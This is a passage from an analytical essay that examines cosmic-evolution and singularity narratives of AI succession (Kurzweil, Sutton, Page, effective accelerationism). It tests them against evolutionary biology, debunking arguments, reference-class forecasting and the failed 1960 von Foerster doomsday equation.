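3. Brains: information in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology: information in hardware and software.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology.
6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads through its matter and energy.

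In Kurzweil's scheme, each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next. Scientists who study the past also use schemes like this. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, a survey of the genus *Homo*, describes Kurzweil's idea of leaps between stages as similar to its own, but his dates as obsolete. However, Kurzweil's first four epochs summarise past events, while the last two are predictions. Numbering all six in one sequence makes the predictions look like part of the historical record.

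In *Virtual Immortality* (first German edition 2004), the religion scholar Oliver Krüger places these ideas in a broad history that includes Enlightenment hopes of progress, theories of evolution and entropy, and Christian eschatology. He identifies religious parallels but doesn't classify the movement as a religion. Bernal is an example of why a single line of descent would be too simple. He grew up Catholic, became a Communist, and published his book long before Teilhard's came out. Yet he took his title from a Christian prayer, and wrote that as religion gives way to science, "the Utopian future of the species" replaces the soul's paradise. Bernal himself was describing a replacement that Blumenberg would have recognised as reoccupation.

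### Sutton, Page and the accelerationists

The story still has influential supporters. Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward). In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he presented AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urged his audience to embrace it with courage and pride (Sutton, 2026).

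Sutton gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He counts four great stages in the universe's history: dust, stars, life, and now designed things that can themselves design. Living things replicate, he argues, so parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand what they make, in his view, so they can change it in new ways and at new speeds. This contrast is much too sharp for today's AI. Developers design the training process but understand only a little of what goes on inside the resulting networks, and in that respect they are closer to parents than Sutton allows.

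Google's co-founder Larry Page held a similar view, according to the physicist Max Tegmark. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes Page arguing with Elon Musk at a party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page maintained that the cosmos was evolving towards digital life, that people should welcome this, and that setting digital minds free would almost certainly turn out well. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being "specieist", of treating some life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon.

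Musk retold the quarrel under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult, according to Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Tegmark's account includes no such remark, and in it Page predicts a good outcome instead of accepting human extinction. Musk had an interest in a dramatic founding story, and both he and Tegmark disagreed with Page, so it would be unwise to rely on either for Page's exact views.

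Tegmark doesn't share Page's position, which he calls "digital utopianism", but he tells a cosmic story of his own. In it, bacteria are Life 1.0 because they evolve both their bodies and their behaviour. People are Life 2.0 because they can learn new behaviour but can't redesign their bodies. Life 3.0 would design both, and Tegmark says it could let the universe "wake up fully". These names imitate software version numbers, as Impett points out in *Prometheus Wired*, and they also make Life 3.0 sound overdue.

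Effective accelerationists, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants faster technological growth, appeal to physics. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He starts from "dissipative adaptation", the biophysicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy can settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate it well. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. He treats evolution, intelligence and capitalism as cases of this principle, and argues that accelerationists should therefore help the process along, with "no particular allegiance" to biology.

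The underlying theorem is sound, but it doesn't support this claim, because it only compares a process with the same process run backwards. If a process produces σ units of entropy, measured in multiples of Boltzmann's constant, it is e^σ times as likely as its reverse. For ten units, that is about 22,000 times. So a burning log is overwhelmingly more likely to turn into ash and smoke than ash and smoke are to turn into a log. But the theorem can't be used to predict whether the log will catch fire, or to compare a fire with the other things that might happen to it. In England's own analysis, that also depends on how hard it is to get from one state to another. Jezos leaves this out when he applies the theorem to the future of civilisation. And even if dissipation were the measure of what the universe favours, intelligence wouldn't be necessary, because a forest fire dissipates a lot of energy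 without it.

### Does evolution have a direction?

Midgley attacked the whole picture in *Evolution as a Religion* (1985). She called it the escalator, because it shows life riding steadily upwards to humanity and on to something higher. She traced it to Lamarck and Herbert Spencer rather than to Darwin, who pictured a branching bush in which each lineage adapts to its own surroundings and no branch is the main one. One of her targets was the biochemist William Day, who extended the line past human beings to a future "Omega man".

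She was right about Darwin, and her point about the main branch is important. Intelligence looks like the theme of evolution to us because we are good at it. If we ranked organisms by number or range of habitats, bacteria would come first. But showing that an idea did not come from Darwin does not refute it. Lamarck could have been wrong about how evolution works and still right that complexity tends to rise. The most complex organisms today are more complex than anything alive three billion years ago, and anyone who denies that evolution has a direction has to explain that increase.

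In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how the maximum complexity of life could rise without anything pushing it up. Life began at about the lowest level of complexity that a living thing can have, a limit Gould called the left wall. A lineage at the wall can become more complex, but it can't become much simpler and stay alive. Even if changes towards simplicity and complexity are equally common away from the wall, some lineages will become far more complex, because they have room to move far only in that direction. The maximum will keep rising, while most lineages stay fairly close to where they began.

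Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. If he staggers for long enough, he will end up in the gutter, although he has no preference for it.

A small model illustrates the size of the effect. A thousand lineages start at the wall, and at each step every lineage moves one place out or one place back, depending on its own coin toss. A lineage at the wall stays there if the toss would move it back. After 100 tosses, the average lineage is seven or eight places out and the furthest is typically about 34 places out. After 10,000 tosses, the average is about 80 and the furthest is about 340. The furthest distance has grown tenfold even though the coin is fair, and the wall is still the most likely single position.

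Biologists can test whether evolution favours complexity or just spreads at random by looking at lineages that start well above the minimum possible complexity. If evolution favours complexity, their descendants should become more complex more often than they become simpler. Gould cited the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals and found no bias towards complexity. Many parasites have become much simpler than their free-living ancestors. Gould concluded that bacteria are still the dominant form of life, as they always have been.

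Richard Dawkins thought that Gould had defined progress in a way that made it easy to dismiss. When predators and prey evolve against each other, each side becomes better equipped over long periods, and Dawkins counted that as progress. Such trends in particular lineages are compatible with Gould's argument, which is only that life as a whole has no drive towards complexity. His argument also rests on few measurements, because nobody has a good measure of the complexity of a whole organism. But it does show that rising complexity in the record of life is no evidence of a drive, since we would see it either way, and this removes the main support for the escalator.

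*Full House* weakens the case for AI less than one might expect. A forecast about AI concerns the highest level of ability reached, and in Gould's model the highest level of complexity also rises. Random spread gives no timetable, and the next rise might be millions of years away. But engineers try to make machines more capable, and investors pay them to do it, so technology has a drive towards progress whether or not evolution does. A reader could therefore accept Gould's argument and still expect superhuman AI by 2040.

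### Is AI the next major transition?

Biology has a more respectable version of the idea of a next step. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry examined the few times evolution changed the kind of thing that evolves. Genes joined into chromosomes, microbes merged to form complex cells, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. After several of these transitions, units that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as part of a larger whole. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted changes in how information is passed on, including the emergence of human language. They didn't think the list revealed a law of progress, and said there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time.

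Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, asked whether people and AI might undergo such a transition together. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist who studies how groups of microbes become individuals, had earlier set out the basic requirement in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023). He argued that children would have to inherit the interactions with AI that affect how well people survive and reproduce. This could happen quite simply if every child received a device loaded with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. The child would inherit genes and software together, and natural selection could then act on the pair.

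His later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), sets out what selection on human–AI composites would require. The composites would have to vary, reproduce as composites, and have offspring that resemble them. The inherited differences would also have to affect how many descendants a composite leaves.

Present AI meets the requirement of variation, since people use different systems in different ways, but it fails on reproduction. Rainey describes today's large language models as having "persistence without descent". Companies retrain and update them, and the improvements carry over to the next version, but no human–AI pair produces another. Parents hand down phones, subscriptions and settings, which leaves traces of inheritance, but Rainey classes this as cultural transmission, and a child can switch to another company's assistant the next day. As for the number of descendants,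 nobody has children only because they are attached to a particular AI system. Rainey mentions, as a borderline case, rules that would allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system, but no society has such rules.

One could object that AI systems copy themselves, or could, far more easily than people do. Rainey treats this as a separate route in which AI lineages reproduce and evolve on their own and then form a partnership with people, much as the ancestors of the complex cell did with each other. At present developers decide which models to copy and modify, so the process looks more like breeding wheat than a partnership between wild species. Businesses might offer a quicker route. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff, and the new business would resemble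 the old one much as offspring resemble a parent. Competition could then favour the business–AI composites that are best at producing copies.

This theory is hard to use in support of a singularity because the evolution it describes may be too slow. Where the composite reproduces through human families, each generation takes about twenty-five years, so even ten generations of selection would take two and a half centuries. Kurzweil expects his last two epochs to begin within a lifetime.

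In a major transition the old units survive as parts of the new one, so the theory also doesn't support Moravec's prediction that our "mind children" will replace us. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one became the basis of the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Sutton's version fits the theory even less well, because he expects that future AIs may be designed rather than replicated. Without reproduction there is no natural selection, and the theory no longer applies.

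AI is also not the only candidate for the next step. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces the journal issue containing Rainey's 2023 paper, describes Andersson and Czárán's proposal that human groups and their cultures formed a higher-level organism at least half a million years ago. It calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others in the issue. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a true evolutionary individual made of people and AI would still need further organisation before it counted as a single thinker. An ant colony, for example, evolves as a unit, but few people believe it has a mind like Omega's.

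Rainey and Hochberg do not say a transition is coming. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release about their article, says the future depends on governance, meaning how societies choose to integrate AI. On this view, biology offers a list of conditions to watch for and possibly prevent.

### Would the next step be good, or inevitable?

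Bernal opened his book by separating "the future of desire" from "the future of fate", and complained that people had never learnt to tell them apart. Advocates of succession often confuse the two, treating evidence that something will happen as a reason to want it.

Accelerationists are the most open about treating the direction of evolution as a guide to what people should do. Jezos writes that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". A reader replied to his post with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients pass to younger living things. The doctor explains the nitrogen cycle, but even if his explanation is correct, it is no reason to let her die. David Hume argued more generally in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts alone. T. H. Huxley, a prominent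 defender of Darwin, applied this point to evolution in 1893, arguing that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process rather than imitating it.

Jezos could fill the gap with an explicit value, for instance that more intelligence in the universe is better. He would then have an ethical argument, but it would rest mostly on that value rather than on thermodynamics. He would also need to say whether it matters if the intelligence feels anything. He says there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, because conscious forms would outcompete it, but he gives no evidence for this.

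Page's charge of specieism raises the same problem. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term, usually spelled "speciesism", by arguing that an animal's suffering counts whatever its species. By the same reasoning, a digital mind's suffering would count whatever it was made of. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. But Singer's argument applies only to beings that can suffer or enjoy something, so the charge of specieism depends on whether machines are conscious, a question Tegmark recalls Page dismissing as a red herring. Even if machines are conscious, equal consideration would protect people as well as AI, so it gives nobody a reason to accept human extinction.

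Sutton's argument for inevitability is more careful and doesn't use evolution. He told Patel that no government or organisation runs the world on humanity's behalf, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks succession to AI or augmented humans follows from these premises. The argument doesn't depend on the four stages of the universe.

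Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last seem open to question. Countries with no common government have restricted some technologies, such as the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though AI is far more tempting to build. And the most intelligent people do not run most countries, so intelligence leads to power only under some conditions. Sutton might answer that the gap between people and other animals is a better guide than the gaps among people. His conclusion is also so broad that a future in which everybody has an implant and one in which nobody survives would both count as succession. "Inevitable over time" sets no deadline, so the claim can't be proved wrong. Elsewhere he has made forecasts that people can score. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he put the chance of something like human-level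 AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

Sutton's best reply is that he doesn't use the direction of the universe to infer that succession would be good. He grants that some outcomes would be bad. He says how we feel about our successors is partly up to us, since we could regard them as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. He warns against the entitled view that whoever was here first should always get their way. People also disagree about what the distant future should be like, so trying to fix it in advance invites conflict. He would rather people worked towards their own local goals.

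This view has some merit, since few people would want their great-grandparents to have decided how they live. Patel objected that Nazis were human too, so counting someone as family doesn't make it safe to give them power. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in 1900 would have been wise to ask what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Parents try to pass on decent values without planning a child's career in detail, and Patel thought people could do the same for AI. Sutton partly agreed and added the condition that change should be voluntary.

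That condition is hard to reconcile with inevitability. If succession is inevitable, people can't refuse it, and asking for their consent is a formality. Sutton may mean that somebody will build the successors whatever the rest of us want, but that nobody will be forced to merge with them or make way for them. Bernal did not count on such restraint, and in his scenario ordinary people would realise that something terrifying had happened only when it was too late to do anything about it.

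## Is resemblance to religion a reason to disbelieve?

Judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it is a mistake that logic textbooks call the genetic fallacy. A critic would make this mistake by concluding that nobody needs to worry about superhuman machines because Moravec and Kurzweil retell an old apocalyptic story. The conclusion wouldn't follow even if Geraci is right that they retell it and historians could trace exactly how it reached them.

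The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives smoking bans as an example of judging an idea by its origin in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry brought this up when Western governments later considered their own bans. It was a bad argument, because the evidence that smoking causes cancer doesn't depend on who acted on it first.

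But Boudry thinks the textbooks go too far when they treat the origin of a belief as always irrelevant. People at a Ouija board put their fingers on a glass and move it with muscle movements too small for them to notice, so when it spells out words, they conclude that a spirit is moving it. This explanation doesn't prove that there are no spirits, but it accounts for the only evidence they had for one. Boudry thinks the origin of a belief stops mattering only when people have solid independent evidence for it, as they do about smoking.

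### Debunking the singularity

Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) states this kind of reasoning precisely. A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause doesn't track the truth. Kahane calls such causes "off track". Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is one example. Another is a mother's doting, which leads her to admire whatever her son does and would have led her to admire the opposite just as much.

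Applied to Kurzweil, his scheme looks like this:

1. Causal premise: Kurzweil believes in the singularity because he inherited a story about the end of the age.
2. Epistemic premise: inheriting that story is an off-track way to form beliefs about machines.
3. Conclusion: Kurzweil's belief is unjustified.

The epistemic premise, that the apocalyptic story arose and spread for reasons unrelated to what computers would be able to do, is hard to deny. Revelation and 4 Ezra were responses to life under Roman rule, and later generations passed the story on partly for the comfort it gave them.

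The causal premise is much harder to establish, because influence isn't enough. The off-track cause has to explain the belief so completely that causes that do track the truth played no part. As Kahane points out, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on relativity. Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease first drew Marx to the subject, he could have found good reasons for his views afterwards. Similarly, a religious story might have made Kurzweil curious about the future of machines, and the evidence might then have convinced him.

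A critic can reply that Kurzweil went looking for evidence because he already wanted to believe. The objection is serious, and Kahane allows for it by distinguishing good reasons that later come to support a belief from rationalisations produced by the original bias. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the belief changes when the evidence does. If Kurzweil would have predicted a singularity even from a flat curve, he is like a doting mother who thinks well of her child whatever the evidence. If a flat curve would have made him postpone it, his belief rests at least partly on the evidence. We can't tell which is true by comparing his books with the Book of Revelation.

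Even if the critic is right about Kurzweil, the argument applies only to him. An engineer who has never read apocalyptic literature could reach the same conclusion from the same graphs, and the argument would not debunk her belief. Kahane also stresses that a debunking argument can only remove someone's justification for a belief, not show that the belief is false.

Debunking works best where people have no further reasons and rely on intuition, which Kahane thinks happens often in matters of value. An engineer who predicts cheaper chips can cite prices, but someone who says the universe *ought* to fill with intelligence will eventually have to say that it just seems right. If an inherited story explains why it seems right, there may be nothing left to support the claim. Kahane's scheme is therefore a stronger objection to the values in the cosmic-evolution narrative than to its predictions.

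### Will humans stay on top?

Kahane warns debunkers to check whether the same argument would undermine their own beliefs. Peter Singer suggests that people may oppose voluntary euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Kahane notes that Nietzsche, who thought Christianity had distorted the whole moral outlook of the West, would have said much the same of Singer's own utilitarianism.

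People who expect a singularity can turn the argument around. In Genesis, God gives humans dominion over every other living thing, and many people who no longer believe in God still assume that humans belong at the top. That belief is flattering, and habit would also produce it, because nobody in recorded history has met a cleverer species. None of these causes depends on what machines will be able to do, so the belief that humans will always be in charge looks as open to debunking as Kurzweil's.

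A critic could answer that humans will probably stay in charge because, for example, machines depend on people for electricity and repairs. That is a fair answer, but it is the same kind of argument as Kurzweil's appeal to his graphs, and both sides would then be arguing about machines. If both had only an inherited story, neither the critic nor Kurzweil would have a justified belief about the future.

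### The record of failed prophecies

Another argument is based only on results, not causes. A forecaster estimating how long a team will take to design a school curriculum can study the plan and the people, or check how long earlier teams took. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* calls these the inside view and the outside view. An outside view needs a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is.

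In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw applied this method to the singularity. According to Yudkowsky's reply, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, taw classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave such beliefs a success rate of 0%.

A past success rate of 0% still leaves the next prediction some chance of coming true. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next attempt succeeds, after *s* successes in *n* attempts, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that, before the first attempt, every possible success rate is equally likely. If 200 predictions of a new world have all failed, the chance for the next is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

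But there is no agreed way to count the failures. Laplace's rule gives about 4.5% for 20 failures and about 0.05% for 2,000. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by the spring of 1844, and when he didn't, they settled on 22 October. That could count as one failure or two, or as thousands if we count believers. Laplace's rule also treats the attempts as separate tests, but many prophets worked from the same few pages of Daniel and Revelation, so their failures provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

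The answer changes far more if we choose a different class. The economist Robin Hanson puts the next singularity in a class of rare events after which growth became much faster. According to his figures, which Yudkowsky quotes, animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the farming population every 860. The industrial economy took 58 years to double at first and now takes about 15.

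Laplace's rule gives very different results for these classes:

| Reference class | Record | What the rule estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world | 0 successes in 200 (an assumed count) | The next such belief comes true | 0.5% |
| Ways of growing before industry | 3 out of 3 gave way to a faster one | Industry eventually does too | 80% |
| Centuries since farming began | 2 revolutions in about 100 | The next century brings another | 3% |

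The 80% figure has no deadline and comes from only three cases, which Hanson picked because growth sped up. The 3% figure has a deadline, but it assumes that revolutions are equally likely in every century, although the gaps between them have been getting shorter. I trust none of these numbers very far. But past economic revolutions are more relevant than past prophecies to whether AI will change society as much as farming or industry did, because they are examples of that kind of change.

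Predictions of human extinction raise a different problem, because nobody would be left to record that one had come true. If civilisations on a thousand planets each had a 10% chance of dying out every century, and those on another thousand had a 0.1% chance, about 350 would survive ten centuries in the first group and about 990 in the second. Historians on all the surviving planets would look back on the same unbroken record of failed extinction predictions, so they couldn't use it to tell which group they were in. They might argue that they are probably in the safer group because more civilisations survive there, but philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid.

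This problem applies only to predictions of extinction. A prediction of paradise leaves witnesses whether or not it comes true, so Kurzweil can't use the problem to excuse the earlier ones that failed. The missing record makes past survival weak evidence of safety, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is high.

### Which past cases count?

Yudkowsky agrees that the outside view works well for some questions. In a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1995), which LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* cites, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A control group expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students likewise expected to finish their essays ten days early and finished one day early, although they knew they usually finished one day early. They would have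 predicted more accurately by relying only on their past experience.

Yudkowsky objects that taw borrowed the authority of these experiments for a completely different kind of question. The students had written many essays, and the next one was about as similar to the earlier ones as those were to each other. He compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Self-improving AI has no such set of similar past cases, so everybody can pick a class that gives the answer they want, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". He would choose the class of huge changes in how the world produces complex designs, which includes the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. He concludes that crying "Outside view!" in such a case is a "conversation-halter", a way to stop people from looking at more evidence.

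Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent years discussing the details and had never tried to stop the conversation. He thought the real issue was whether Yudkowsky's own abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", had a good record of supporting predictions. Years earlier, in a mailing-list discussion called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) had said that no past situation was similar enough to provide an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005) suggested looking at earlier cases in which people had said that nothing was similar to the event they were predicting.

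Hanson's suggestion identifies a real weakness in Yudkowsky's position. Someone who makes a prediction without a reference class needs some other protection against overconfidence. In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed using causal reasoning only for weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. Such predictions are modest, but nobody can score them without a date or a probability. Yudkowsky also said in 2005 that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed", so his objection counts against optimists who offer exact dates too.

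Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his own AI forecasts, wanted people to stop using the term "outside view" because they were applying it to trend lines, expert surveys, corrections for bias and the plain feeling that a claim was too weird. He argued that the experiments mostly supported the original method, which was to take a set of similar cases and count. Someone who says that the singularity sounds like a doomsday cult may have a reasonable suspicion, but they haven't counted similar cases, so they can't cite those experiments as support.

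Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more sympathetic to the feeling that a claim is too wild, and tried to quantify it in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). When a founder says their start-up will be the next Google, we can reply that there are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none become anything like Google, so the founder has to explain why theirs is different. Karnofsky asked what the equivalent reply would be for AI.

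Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century in human history at 15–30%, but one of his own calculations counts against that estimate. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, a randomly chosen one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. He argued that our time is unusual for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. But he granted that arguments about AI would still have to make up a roughly hundredfold difference.

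He got a much milder result from a report by Open Philanthropy that estimated the chance of human-level AI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Given 65 years of failure from 1956 to 2021, Laplace's rule gives about a 19% chance of success by 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for a problem this hard. The report used more cautious assumptions and estimated an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

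Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He described the report's numbers as lower than his but not by much, which is fair for 2036 but understates the gap for 2060. Still, a few decades of failure are a much weaker objection than two hundred failed prophecies.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a suspicious story with other evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader starts out giving a 10% chance to an intelligence explosion this century. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds that fit what she knows, 100 will have an explosion and 900 won't.

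She then learns that people in her world tell an apocalyptic story about AI, and she thinks people are twice as likely to tell it when it is false. If they tell it in 80% of the worlds without an explosion and 40% of the worlds with one, that leaves 720 worlds without an explosion and 40 with one. The probability she gives an explosion therefore falls to 40 in 760, or about 5%.

Suppose she next sees evidence about the machines themselves that turns up in 60% of the remaining worlds with an explosion and 10% of those without one, so it is six times as likely if an explosion is coming. That leaves 24 worlds with an explosion and 72 without, and her estimate of the probability of an explosion rises to 25%.

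A factor of six is not outlandish. To get from the report's 13% to his own 50% by 2060, Karnofsky would need evidence nearly seven times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong. The factor of two against the story is harder to defend. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, distinguishes merely unreliable sources from "anti-reliable" ones, which produce false beliefs much more often than true ones. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable, but it is right about half the time, so its answer is no evidence either way. If people would tell the apocalyptic story equally often whether or not it was true, the reader should ignore it and stay at 10%.

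To lower her estimate at all, the critic has to show that people tell the story more often when it is false than when it is true. To lower it from 10% to the 0.5% figure from the failed prophecies, they would have to tell it about 22 times as often when it is false. People would then tell an apocalyptic story in less than 5% of the worlds where superhuman machines were on the way. That seems very unlikely, because people who saw such machines coming would probably talk a great deal about the end of the world.

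The example assumes that the story and the evidence are separate. If the people who tell the story also chose which evidence to publish, favorable evidence would be common even if they were wrong. If this cut the factor from six to two, she would be back at 10%.

### Testimony and measurement

People often take the fact that others believe something as evidence that it is true. If many AI researchers expect superhuman machines, an outsider may reasonably suppose that they see something in their work that the rest of us can't. Klement defends arguments of this form, which conclude that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. He adds that other explanations of the belief can defeat such arguments. The resemblance to religion may supply one. If researchers would find the story attractive whatever their machines could do, their agreement is weaker evidence. It is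 still some evidence if they have been right about similar questions before.

Enthusiasm should count for even less as evidence. Kurzweil hopes that technology will bring back his father, so he would strongly want to believe in it even if the evidence were poor. Boudry makes a similar point about a friend with delusions of persecution who claims the CIA is tapping his phone. The friend could be right, but we would no longer believe it just because he said so. A recording device inside the phone would still be evidence, since we could examine it ourselves.

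The same goes for measurements. When a laboratory reports how long a task an AI system can complete, other people can repeat the test and should get roughly the same result, whatever the first team believed about the end of the world. A measurement's origin still matters, because we trust it based on how it was made. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky observes that people who can't judge one of Deep Blue's chess moves still trust it because they understand how the program searches for moves.

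Models combine calculations that anyone can check with inputs that readers may have to take on trust. The sum in Yudkowsky's chain-reaction argument can be checked regardless of whether its author had religious hopes. But somebody also has to supply *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. If *k* is an enthusiast's guess rather than a measurement, it is still testimony, even when it appears in a formula.

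Even an accurate measurement can mislead if someone chose it for the wrong reasons. An enthusiast could plot a dozen accurate curves and publish only the one that reaches human intelligence within his lifetime. Readers could repeat his measurements without finding a mistake. To detect the selection, they would have to look at the curves he left out and check whether later data followed the published one.

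## What became of the curves that put a date on the singularity?

The most famous of these curves, from an equation published in *Science* in 1960, predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported that the day passed normally. The equation had worked well for about thirty years, and demographers can explain quite precisely why it stopped working.

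### The doomsday equation

Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows population growth until their numbers level off. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that a larger human population might instead cope better with nature and grow faster, because people can talk to each other and form coalitions. They tested this idea against 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

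In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, *N*. If each person adds a fixed amount *k* to the annual growth rate (this is not the *k* in Yudkowsky's chain reaction), then:

d*N*/d*t* = *kN* × *N* = *kN*²

Under exponential growth, the growth rate and the doubling time stay fixed. Here each doubling of the population also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 100 years, the next three take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years.

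The date can be calculated from 1/*N*, which by the chain rule changes at a rate of −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t* = −*k*. It therefore falls in a straight line from its starting value 1/*N*₀ and reaches zero after 1/(*kN*₀) years, when *N* becomes infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) gives *k* as 5 × 10⁻¹² per year, so every extra billion people adds half a percentage point to annual growth. With three billion people in 1960, 1/(*kN*₀) is 66.7 years, which gives a date of late 2026.

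Von Foerster and his co-authors let the data choose the exponent, and it came out very close to the simple case:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. He had trained as a magician, according to the historian MacEachern in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, and he never admitted the joke in public. In a serious tone, the paper also runs the formula backwards to date the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

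It is harder to tell whether the paper makes a forecast. In its subtitle, human population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". That is a projection, a statement of what follows if a trend continues. The paper's authors replied to critics in 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists on his website. Yet the original paper also says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Showing that the trend stopped doesn't refute a projection, as it could a forecast, because it shows only that the "if" was false.

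### How the formula did

| Start of year | Population by the formula | Actual population (approx.) | Annual growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.5 billion | 2.9% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

For the first half of its run, the formula was more accurate than professional projections. According to Nautilus, an essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbola did not. In 1987 Umpleby titled an article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population ahead of the formula as late as 1994, whereas SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it behind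 from about 1993. The actual and predicted populations were so close in those years that the answer depends on whose population estimates one uses.

The last column of the table shows that the formula began to fail much earlier. The actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, then fell. The formula required only 1.5% in 1960, so the population at first grew faster than predicted, and this early excess hid the later slowdown. From about 1980 the formula required more than 2.1%, a rate the world never reached again. Checking the growth rate, which is what the theory was about, could therefore have revealed the problem more than a decade before the population total did in the 1990s.

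The formula is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If doomsday moves to 2032, the latest date within that margin, and the rest of the formula stays the same, it still gives about 25 billion people for the start of 2025.

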